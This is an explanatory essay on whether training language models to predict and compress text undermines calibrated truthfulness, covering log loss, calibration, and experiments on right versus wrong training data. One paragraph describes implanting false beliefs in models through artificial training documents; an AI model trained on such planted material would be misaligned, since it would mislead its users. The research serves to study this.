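# Does Training Language Models to Compress Text Work Against Calibrated Truthfulness?

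## What next-token loss measures, and what the question asks

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. They sometimes state falsehoods fluently and with no sign of doubt, and researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

One explanation for language models' false or overconfident statements is the training objective itself. In the first stage of training, developers reward a model for predicting text, which is mathematically equivalent to compressing it into as few bits as possible. This objective has no term for truth, so a model may make false statements, or place more confidence in them than its record justifies, because it compresses well. Testing this explanation requires knowing exactly what the objective measures and distinguishing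 the words "accurate", "truthful", "honest" and "calibrated", which many discussions treat as interchangeable.

### From probabilities to bits

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, four or five characters long on average in English. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Multiplying the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually appear in a passage gives its probability for the whole passage.

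Language models are trained on text that people have already written. At each position, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms in base 2, the penalty is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2, and ten bits for 1/1024. The average penalty per token is called the log loss, or cross-entropy. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to lower this average.

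The same quantity appears when we store the text. A string of *n* binary digits can distinguish 2ⁿ alternatives, so if all of them are equally likely, each has probability *p* = 1/2ⁿ and takes *n* = −log₂ *p* bits. The formula also applies when the probabilities are unequal, so more likely alternatives should get shorter codes. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can do better on average.

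Arithmetic coding reaches this limit almost exactly. Suppose a biography continues with the tokens "born in May", and the model gives them probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it into one piece for each possible next token, with widths equal to the tokens' probabilities. It keeps the piece for the token that occurred, cuts that piece up in the same way, and so on.

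| Token | Probability | Cost in bits | Interval after this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| born | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| in | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| May | 1/8 | 3 | 0.609375 to 0.625 |

The last interval has width 1/64, the product of the three probabilities. Its lower end, 39/64, is 0.100111 in binary, so the coder stores the six digits 100111. A receiver with the same model repeats the cuts, checks at each stage which piece contains the number, and recovers the three tokens. The three penalties also add up to six bits, so the log loss is 2 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss, here 2² = 4, which corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "May" a probability of 1/2 would need four bits for the phrase, and its perplexity would be about 2.5.

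Real probabilities are rarely such convenient fractions, so rounding makes the code slightly longer. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) puts the excess at no more than two bits for a complete text of any length. Code length, log loss and perplexity therefore express the same measurement in different ways.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues attached language models to an arithmetic coder and used them to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model trained mostly on text, shrank the Wikipedia data to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. It also beat specialised formats on the other data, shrinking images to 48.0%, compared with 58.5% for PNG, and speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla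 43.4% and 16.4%, which doesn't change the ranking.) However, *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) reports that two Llama 2 models did worse than FLAC in nearly all cases.

Those percentages leave out the size of the model. If Chinchilla's parameters are counted as part of the compressed file, the file is about 140 times the size of the original data. "Compression" can therefore mean two things. The training loss measures the bits needed to store the text *given* the model, without counting the bits needed to store the model itself. People also speak of a model compressing the internet into its parameters, meaning that a finite set of numbers has to hold whatever the model has learned. This is a limit on memory, which engineers set when they choose the model's size. It isn't part of the loss, so it is a separate consideration in the argument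 about truthfulness.

The equivalence is also less symmetrical than the title of Delétang and colleagues' paper suggests. Any good predictor yields a good compressor, but a good compressor may not yield a good predictor. When Delétang and colleagues used the compressor gzip as a predictor to generate images, the results were much noisier than with Chinchilla. Mazor and colleagues proved that a compressor yields an equally good predictor if it preserves order, so that texts earlier in dictionary order get earlier codes. Without that condition, the conversion can fail badly, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which much of cryptography relies). An efficient compressor can then shrink text from some sources to the theoretical minimum, while every efficient predictor's loss stays far above it. The argument about truthfulness requires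 only that good predictors yield good compressors.

### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Even a perfect model pays something for each token, because writers have choices. Write *p* for the probabilities with which tokens really follow one another in the text and *q* for the model's probabilities. The expected log loss then splits in two:

$$L(q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

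The first term, *H*(*p*), is the entropy of the text, which is the loss of a model whose probabilities are exactly right. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss caused by errors in the model's probabilities. It is zero only when *q* equals *p*, and it is the only term that training can reduce. Suppose that after "born in" the text continues with "May" half the time and "June" half the time. A model that gives each month a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit every time. A model that gives "May" 1/4 and "June" 3/4 has a loss of 2 bits half the time and 0.415 bits the other half, which averages 1.21 bits. Of that average, 1 bit is entropy and 0.21 bits is divergence.

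Text alone doesn't reveal how much of a real model's loss is divergence, because nobody knows the true probabilities behind what people write, as *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out. Researchers therefore extrapolate. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) assumed that the divergence would vanish with unlimited data, model size and computing power, so the loss would level off at the entropy. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) applied a similar method to web pages from August 2026. The best model they measured, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.48 bits per byte of text, where a byte is roughly one English character and takes eight bits uncompressed. They estimated that the loss would level off at 0.46, with a range from 0.38 to 0.48. By the central estimate, about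 5% of that model's loss is still reducible, though the range allows anything from nothing to about a fifth.

The floor also depends on how much earlier text the predictor can use. Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next character, and his results suggested that the benefit of more context levelled off at around 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, did the same with language models and found that the code length of web text was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context.

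### Base models and assistants

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it produces a likely continuation, which may be an answer or more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good answers or reward it for answers that score well. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they reward answers that people are predicted to prefer. The equivalence with compression describes the objective of the base stage, but an assistant is shaped by both that stage and post-training.

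### Accuracy, truthfulness, honesty, calibration and abstention

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A person who is asked for a colleague's birthday and has never heard it is in the same position. He can guess ("3 July"), bluff ("3 July, definitely, I was at the party"), give odds ("I could name a date, but I'd have one chance in 365"), or say that he doesn't know.

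Factual accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. The guess and the bluff have the same tiny chance of being correct, and "I don't know" has none. If accuracy is the only measure, bluffing carries no penalty and declining to answer is the worst policy.

Truthfulness means avoiding false statements, whether by being right or by declining to answer. This standard reverses the earlier order. The guess and the bluff almost always fail, while the man who gives odds and the man who declines both pass. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test built around popular misconceptions, counts "No comment" as a truthful answer. A model that repeated it for every question would get full marks for truthfulness, so the test also scores informativeness. The best model in the 2021 paper was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

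Abstention means declining to answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) separates it from error by grading each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two models might each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, while one abstains on the remaining 60 and the other gets them all wrong. Their accuracy is the same, but the model that abstains is much more truthful.

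Honesty means saying what one believes, including how sure one is, whether or not the belief is true. The bluffer is dishonest even if the birthday is 3 July. A colleague who misread the staff list and sincerely says "3 July" is honest but wrong. The bare guess is a borderline case, harmless in a quiz but misleading to someone about to order a cake. *Truthful AI* (2021) presents these distinctions as a triangle in which honesty connects statements to beliefs, truthfulness connects statements to the world, and being "undeluded" connects beliefs to the world.

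It isn't obvious what counts as a belief in a language model, so measuring honesty requires a working definition. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then give the model a reason to say something else and check whether it contradicts that belief. By this definition, a hallucination isn't necessarily a lie, because the model may not hold a contrary belief. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) criticizes papers for using "honesty" to mean too many different things, and its own definition also requires a model to point out when a question is invalid.

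Confidence is calibrated over many answers if, among those given with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. If someone guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers and gives each guess one chance in 365, he should be right about once. He is well calibrated but knows almost nothing about their birthdays. Similarly, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a language model that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token is fully calibrated but useless. A model's confidence can also appear both in the probabilities it computes and in phrases such as "I'm fairly sure", and the definition of calibration doesn't require the two to agree.

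Calibrated truthfulness combines two of these demands. The model should avoid false statements, and its confidence in the statements it makes should match how often they are right.

### The claim in five premises

Spelled out, the case against the compression objective runs as follows.

1. The loss rewards matching text and not the world. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, puts it briefly: "models compress text, not reality". If many pages warn that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis, a model lowers its loss by giving that warning a high probability. Lin and colleagues call the resulting errors imitative falsehoods.
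2. Matching text yields calibrated probabilities. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score.
3. A calibrated generator must sometimes state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect, using a weaker notion of calibration than the one defined above.
4. Limited memory makes some of these falsehoods confident. A model with finitely many parameters cannot store every rare fact, and on this premise some of what it fails to store comes out as a firm wrong answer rather than as visible doubt.
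5. Later training cannot repair this. Whatever the base stage has built in, post-training can at most cover up.

In this argument, compression improves calibration, and calibration makes falsehoods unavoidable. The theorem about falsehoods applies only if matching text produces calibrated probabilities. If post-training can fix the problem, the argument may still be correct about base models, but it gives no reason to expect the same problem in the assistants people use.

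## Whether the loss favours truth or only regularity in the text

According to the first premise, the loss rewards matching the text, whether or not it is true. The main objection is that truth may be easier to compress. All the correct answers in a mathematics book follow from a few rules, whereas careless mistakes take many different forms. A model would therefore save more bits by learning the rules than by learning the mistakes, and compression would favour true statements even though the loss has no term for truth.

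### The description-length argument

The objection draws on minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978 as a principle for choosing between theories. To apply it, we count the bits needed to write down each theory, add the bits needed to write down the data with that theory's help, and choose the theory with the smallest total.

Suppose we want to store 1,000 problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and the rules that generate the right solutions take 500 bits. The number of bits needed for the wrong solutions depends on whether their errors follow a pattern. If each contains one of eight equally likely errors, chosen at random, recording the errors takes 3 bits per problem, or 3,000 bits in all. If every wrong solution follows the same false rules, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, those rules may take about 500 bits, as many as the true ones.

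Krestnikov, whose experiments test this argument, writes the total length as

$$L(T_1) + L(T_2) + L(\{z_i\}) + \sum_i L(a_i \mid T_{z_i})$$

Here *T*₁ is the true system, *T*₂ is the false one, and *z*ᵢ records which of them produced answer *i*. The last term covers whatever the system does not determine about the answer. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, recording *z*ᵢ takes one bit per solution. If the false system has *N* rules and applies them at random, specifying which rule was used takes another log₂ *N* bits per wrong answer, which is 1 bit for two rules and 3.3 for ten. If this argument is right, truth has no advantage over a single consistent false rule, but gains an advantage that grows as the false system becomes more complicated.

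However, next-token loss doesn't count the bits for the theory, because the theory is part of the model. If half the solutions in the text are wrong, a model minimises the loss by giving wrong solutions half the probability, however messy they are. Its loss on whether the next solution is right or wrong then averages 1 bit, compared with 1.024 bits for a model that gives right solutions 59%. Favouring truth beyond its frequency in the text therefore raises the loss slightly, so any such preference has to come from the way models learn. For example, a small model might learn a simple rule before it has learned the full range of errors. Krestnikov accordingly presents the argument as a description of an idealised learner, not as a theorem about how neural networks train.

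### Training on right and wrong mathematics

Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, and gave each one a correct and an incorrect step-by-step solution. He then trained small language models (transformers with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters) from scratch on these solutions alone.

One problem is to simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, which equals 2*x* + 15. In the random condition, the wrong solution contains an unpredictable slip and might end in 2*x* + 11. In the coherent condition, every wrong solution to this type of problem uses the same false rule. Here the rule turns 3(2*x* + 5) into 6*x* + 5, so the solution ends in 2*x* + 5.

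The first version of the paper appeared in March 2026 under the title *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*. It relied on pair accuracy, the share of problems for which the model has a lower log loss on the right solution than on one wrong solution. With right and wrong solutions in equal numbers, the smallest models scored 83.1% against random errors and 47.2% against coherent ones. Krestnikov concluded that training favours truth when errors are scattered, but not when they form a consistent system.

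The latest version shows that most of the apparent preference came from the way pair accuracy treats multiple wrong answers. Suppose half the solutions to a type of problem are right and the other half each contain one of five equally common errors. A model that matches these frequencies gives 50% to the right answer and 10% to each wrong one. Pair accuracy is then 100%, because the right answer is more probable than any single wrong one, even though the model gives it no more probability than its share of the solutions. If all the wrong solutions share one answer, such a model gives each answer 50%, and pair accuracy falls to chance. Pair accuracy can therefore differ between random and coherent errors even when the model gives the truth the same probability.

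To correct for this, Krestnikov listed every wrong answer that his error generator could have produced, added up their probabilities, and calculated the right answer's share of the total. In the example the share is 50%, as it should be for a model with no preference. For the 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors, pair accuracy was 87.4% but the share was 59.0%, which reduced the advantage over chance from 37 points to 9. A second collection, in which each problem appeared only once, with either a right or a wrong solution, gave 59.4%.

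The share in these main collections stayed close to 50% or slightly below it when the errors were coherent. The difference between scattered and coherent errors therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the first version suggested.

The results for smaller models are harder to interpret. With random errors, the share was 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters, 31.6% at 12 million and 44.1% at 26 million. These figures don't show a preference for falsehood, because a model that hasn't learned the mathematics also spreads its probability over wrong answers. When Krestnikov trained models only on correct solutions, the 3.5-million-parameter model gave right answers only 64.1% of the probability, while the 86-million-parameter model gave them 99.7%. He considers the preference for right answers established at 86 million parameters but not below.

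The models did even worse on problems they had never seen. Krestnikov trained further models on 500,000 texts and tested them on about 2,500 new problems, comparing only answers of equal length. A model with no preference between right and wrong solutions would score between 50% and 51.3%, because a few of the solutions are identical. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model scored 45.5%. Only models of a newer design, Qwen3, scored clearly above the range, with 56.8% at 418 million parameters and 54.9% at 474 million. A 413-million-parameter model of the older GPT-2 design scored 52.3% in one training run and 50.1% in another, so it is unclear whether it had any preference. With coherent errors, every model scored within about 2.5 points of 50%.

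Scattered errors can still help truth in practice without any preference in the model. Suppose right solutions make up only a quarter of the text and five slips share the rest, at 15% each. A system that always outputs its single most probable answer will give the right one. What Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models wrote fits this pattern. Models trained with random errors solved 79.5% of differentiation problems and 70.4% of factoring problems, compared with 56.5% and 38.3% for models trained with coherent errors. (On multi-step arithmetic, the models trained with random errors solved none.)

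### Whether description length explains the preference

If description length explains the preference, the preference should grow as the false system gets longer. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov reported that it did, after giving the smallest models false systems with up to ten rules per problem type and choosing among the rules at random. Pair accuracy rose steadily with the number of rules, but the share of probability on the right answer didn't.

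| False rules per problem type | Pair accuracy | Share on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

With more false rules, the model has to split the same probability among more wrong answers, so pair accuracy would rise even if nothing else changed. The latest version withdraws the claim that more false rules strengthen the preference for truth.

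These models had only 3.5 million parameters and were weak at mathematics, which could have hidden a real effect. A more direct test used all four model sizes and four false systems of increasing description length, which Krestnikov labelled 1, 4, 16 and 64. At 86 million parameters, where the models do the mathematics well, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, without the predicted rise.

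This test also produced an exception to the result about coherent errors. The shortest false system, a single rule, should have tied with the truth, but the right answer's share was above 50% at every model size (62.6%, 63.0%, 57.5% and 55.6%, from smallest to largest). So the finding that models don't prefer the truth to a consistent falsehood holds for the main collections, but not for every false rule Krestnikov tried.

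In another test, Krestnikov examined whether it matters that the model can predict the specific wrong answer. Each wrong answer was the correct product plus a number from a fixed table of ten. In one version, a single digit calculated from the problem determined which number was added, so a model could learn to predict the error. If the product is 84 and the digit selects the number 3, the wrong answer is always 87. In other versions, the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn.

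With the one-digit version, the right answer's total share fell below 50% in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. As the choice came to depend on more digits, the models learned it less well and the share returned to about 50%. This fits a modified form of the description-length argument, in which an error adds bits only if a model can't predict from the problem which error it will be, however long the false system takes to write down.

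The evidence for that modified argument is limited. The right answer still had more probability than the wrong answer the digit selected, so the models hadn't adopted the false system. The share may have fallen because they had become less sure of the right answer. The collections with predictable and unpredictable errors also contained different problems, and the models with over a billion parameters were trained for less than half a pass through their text. Krestnikov therefore treats compression as an interpretation of his results, not something he measured. He did try to measure it with the file compressor gzip, but the correlation between compressibility and pair accuracy wasn't statistically significant, and several data points came from the inflated multi-rule scores.

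He also tried to extend the result to Wikipedia by replacing names and other entities with wrong ones. The test of scattered errors failed because each correct entity had an average of 2,764 possible replacements, whose combined probability far exceeded that of the correct entity even in models trained on unaltered text. Those models scored between 1.7% and 5.6%, when they should have scored close to 100%. The evidence that models prefer truth to scattered errors therefore comes from mathematics problems.

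### How frequency changes the result

When a false system is consistent, models favour whichever answer is more common in the training text. The smallest models gave the right solution a higher probability than the coherent wrong one in 47.2% of pairs when the two were equally common. That fell to 27.8% when 40% of the solutions were right, 14.7% at 30% and 9.6% at 20%. Each problem has only one wrong answer here, so pair accuracy isn't inflated. The loss also encourages these low scores. If 80% of solutions follow the false rule, a model that matches the text gives the false answer a probability of 80% on every problem, and so ranks it above the right answer every time.

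The results differ when the errors are scattered. Krestnikov gave the 86-million-parameter models four different random errors for every correct solution, so only 20% of the solutions were right. The models assigned 36.1% of the probability to the right answers, or 31.4% when he compared only answers of equal length. Both figures are above 20%, but most of the probability still went to the errors. In the first version of the paper, he presented a pair accuracy of 66.7%, with only 10% of solutions correct, as evidence that truth prevails even in a small minority. In the latest version, he says such figures are not evidence of a preference, because the probability of an error is split among several wrong answers and each pair includes only one of them.

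### Conflicting claims in ordinary text

The mathematics problems don't show who wrote them, and most have answers that follow from rules. A model has to learn other facts, such as a poet's birthplace, from statements in the text, and repetition matters a great deal for these facts.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of quiz questions. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

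Questions about rare facts do not seem to be inherently harder, since people who could see the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that lost many documents, which suggests that training on those documents caused the model to know the answers. The document counts are rough, since only about 60% of the documents they checked by hand contained relevant information.

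According to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the link between frequency and recall appears early in training and gets stronger. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports that models recognise a fact more readily when its subject is a frequently mentioned entity and its object a rare one than when a logically equivalent statement reverses the two.

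These studies count support for correct answers, but the premise is about texts that disagree. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions on which web sources give different answers. For example, one site gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. The best of the 32 models they tested, Moonshot's Kimi K3, recalled both accounts on 52.4% of the questions and only one on 45.3%. Models tended to recall the account that more documents supported. Both accounts in each pair have reputable sources, so the study tests how well models retain disagreements from their training text, not whether they favour truth over falsehood.

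Besides frequency, signs of a text's source also affect which claims a model favours. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them in different styles. A newspaper-style text might say that a woman was born in Nanjing in 2012, while a novel-style text said she was born in Paris in 1803. They trained LLaMA 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on equal numbers of both and checked which version it gave a higher probability.

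The newspaper version won 63.9% of comparisons with novels and 60.7% of comparisons with social media. Correctly spelled texts won 59.5% against misspelled ones, while newspapers and scientific reports did equally well. Each style had only one version of each fact, so the splitting that inflated Krestnikov's pair accuracy did not affect these figures. Newspapers still beat novels when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just matching their style.

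Li and colleagues suspected that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed the biographies to two groups of fictional newspapers. For some of the people, they added texts in a neutral style, most of which agreed with one of the groups. The model then favoured that group's claims about *other* people, for whom no neutral texts had been added. The preference for newspapers over novels, which are real styles, could change in the same way. It disappeared when neutral texts supported both equally, and reversed when nine in ten supported the novels.

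Predicting text can favour reliable sources. If newspapers usually agree with other texts and novels often don't, a claim in a newspaper is a better guide to what other texts will contain. But the model has learned only a sign of agreement with other texts, so if careful writers in a collection mostly repeated the same mistake, the same process would favour the mistake. The experiments used an existing model, trained further on invented biographies, so they don't show how strong the effect is when a model learns from the web.

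There is some evidence that the source of a claim has only a weak effect on whether models come to believe it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts by training models on artificial documents, and the models weren't strongly influenced by which people or institutions made the claims. Consistency between the documents and direct repetition of the false fact made a large difference, while the realism of the documents mattered much less. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the implanted beliefs somewhat, which agrees with Li and colleagues' result about formality.

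### Whether models learn what truthful writers have in common

If some writers are reliable on many subjects, a model could predict them better by learning what they have in common. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, call such a group of writers a persona. They hypothesise that a model infers from the context whether the writer belongs to a truthful or an untruthful group, and continues the text accordingly.

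Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, a model already trained to follow instructions, on true answers to questions about popular misconceptions from TruthfulQA. The questions had no facts in common, so learning that blood type doesn't determine personality couldn't give the model the answer to a question about the climate. Yet the share of truthful answers to unseen questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers reduced it to 10%, and training on ordinary quiz questions brought no improvement. Joshi and colleagues infer that training changed which persona the model used rather than teaching it individual answers.

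Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. The paper acknowledges that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and that "no" is often the right answer. A model could learn to say "no" more often without learning anything general about truthful writers. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a clear effect, lowering the score to 30.7%.

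To get more control, Joshi and colleagues ran an artificial experiment. They invented symbols for arithmetic operations and gave each symbol a true and a false meaning. For example, if a symbol's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, the true answer for 3 and 2 is 5 and the false answer is 1. They then trained a small transformer on equations by several fictional speakers.

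In one dataset, some speakers used the true meanings of nearly all the symbols, while another used mostly false ones. When the model was then shown a new speaker who was truthful about three symbols, it correctly predicted that the speaker would be truthful about a fourth. In another dataset, each of the original speakers was truthful about some symbols and untruthful about others, with little overlap between speakers. This data still included the true meaning of every symbol, but the model predicted that the new speaker would use the false meaning of the fourth. The data therefore has to contain a recognisable group of truthful writers for the model to generalise as it did in the first case. In this experiment a label identified each speaker, whereas a model trained on the web must infer the writer from the text.

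In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) connect this idea directly to the loss. True statements tend to occur near each other, as do false ones, so a model that detects a falsehood early in a passage can predict the rest of it better. They found that a very small transformer trained on data of this kind first memorised individual facts. Over a longer period, it developed an internal distinction between true and false statements, which lowered its loss.

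So the loss can reward a model for distinguishing true statements from false ones. The model lowers its loss by using this distinction to continue true passages with true statements and false passages with false ones. If it continued a conspiracy theorist's post with corrections, it would usually predict the post worse. The loss therefore doesn't favour true *output*, and the first premise is right on that point, but this doesn't mean that compression leaves a model unable to distinguish truth from error.

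### A myth repeated more often than its correction

The loss favours truth least on subjects where there is a popular myth. People usually repeat a myth as the same claim, so the probability of error isn't split among different false claims, and the myth may appear in the text more often than its correction. An example is the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

However, a model predicts each token from its context, so the overall count doesn't determine what it will say. Suppose, with invented figures, that forum posts repeat the knuckle myth 90% of the time and medical pages 5% of the time. If a question's wording suggests a forum with probability 0.7 and a medical page with probability 0.3, a model that matches the text gives the myth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 65%. If the wording makes a medical page 95% likely, the myth gets about 9%. The model has learned the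 correction in both cases, but in the first it repeats the myth because the myth is the more likely continuation.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the proportion of false statements. They continued training Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about well-known facts. Some statements gave the right answer and others gave a single plausible wrong one, for instance that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest animal.

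When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. Unclear answers stayed between about 25% and 35% in most cases, so the false answers mainly replaced correct ones, with no increase in visible doubt.

The models' original training had included these facts, which may explain why the models still favoured the true version when half the statements were false. They favoured the false version once most of the statements were false. However, the test is more concentrated than anything on the web, because the additional training contained only statements about the chosen facts.

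A real myth also appears alongside text that conflicts with it, including medical studies and accounts of how joints work. In his first version, Krestnikov tested whether such conflicts help by adding observations that contradicted a false multiplication rule. For example, the rule predicted 40 items, but someone counted 50. This didn't restore a preference for the true rule. The false rule was wrong by a predictable amount, so the model could learn the discrepancy as one more regularity.

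Building checks from other areas of mathematics into the problems worked better. The right solution then won 70.9% of pairs in the smallest models and 60.5% in the largest, compared with 47.2% and 51.4% without the checks. Krestnikov measured only pair accuracy here, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the comparison suggests that a conflict with other text doesn't favour truth if a model can predict the conflict as easily as the myth.

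Tests of real myths give conflicting results on whether models or people make more errors. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested people and several AI models on 28 statements about autism, and the models made more errors (44.8% compared with 36.2%). *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports the opposite for myths such as the idea that people are either left-brained or right-brained.

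The subjects of the myths may explain part of the difference. In the autism study, the models did better than people on claims that scientific writing has widely debunked, such as the idea that screen use causes autism, but worse on claims about social and emotional life, such as the idea that autistic people have no empathy. Nearly a fifth of the people in the study were close to someone autistic, so they had evidence besides what they had read. We would expect this pattern if models depend on how often a correction appears and in what kinds of text. Confirming this explanation would require counting the myths and their corrections in the training data, as Kandpal and colleagues did for quiz answers.

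## Why minimising log loss tends to produce calibrated probabilities

The second premise is that matching text yields calibrated probabilities. It relies on log loss penalising both overconfidence and underconfidence with extra bits. We assume for now that the text is accurate, so that predicting the text and predicting what is true are the same task.

Suppose 70% of the claims of a certain type are right, and a model gives each of them the same probability *q* of being right. Its log loss is −log₂ *q* for a right claim and −log₂(1 − *q*) for a wrong one.

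| Probability of "right" | Bits if right | Bits if wrong | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 2.00 |

If 70% of a set of claims are true, and a model assigns every claim the same probability, its average log loss is lowest when that probability is 0.7. A model that assigns 0.9 to every claim does worse than one that assigns 0.5, because its lower loss on the true claims doesn't make up for its higher loss on the false ones.

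Some other penalties lack this property. If the penalty were 1 minus the probability given to the actual outcome, then for statements that are true seven times in ten, the average penalty would be 0.42 for a model that assigns them a probability of 0.7, 0.34 for one that assigns 0.9, and 0.30 for one that assigns 1. The best policy would then be to assign a probability of 1 to all of these statements, although three in ten are false.

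*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a score proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The paper traces the idea to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. Log loss is strictly proper. A wrong report increases the expected loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and reported probabilities, which is 0.22 bits for a model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to claims that are right 70% of the time.

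### Calibration short of the optimum

Real models never reach the lowest possible loss, so this property alone doesn't make them calibrated. But a model can be calibrated without being optimal. Suppose half the claims in the example are right 90% of the time and the other half 50%, so that together they are still right 70% of the time. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart and gives every claim a probability of 70% is calibrated, but its loss is above the minimum. Stating the wrong probability also raises the loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split the divergence into these two parts, missing information and calibration error.

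| Model's prediction | Entropy | Missing information | Calibration error | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every claim | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| 0.7 for every claim | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 for one kind, 0.5 for the other | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |

Suppose 70% of a set of claims are true. A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is well above the minimum because it doesn't distinguish the true claims from the false ones. A model that assigns 0.9 to every claim also has calibration error, which it can remove by replacing 0.9 with 0.7. Reducing the rest of the loss requires learning something about the individual claims, so we might expect training to remove calibration error first.

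Minimising log loss doesn't always produce calibrated probabilities, even when training finds the lowest loss available to a given type of model. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data, minimises log loss and can be badly calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which yes and no are equally common. A measurement is spread evenly between −3 and 1 when the answer is no, and between −1 and 3 when it is yes. The answer is therefore always no when the measurement is below −1, always yes when it is above 1, and equally likely to be either in between.

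An S-shaped curve can't match these steps. The best-fitting curve gives "yes" a probability of about 80% on both sides of 1, although the true frequency is 50% just below 1 and 100% just above it. A model that gave "yes" 50% everywhere would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss than the curve, so in this example lowering the loss makes calibration worse.

Anyone could lower the curve's loss by changing every output between about 19% and 81% to 50%, every lower output to 0% and every higher one to 100%. Logistic regression can't produce the corrected curve because it isn't S-shaped.

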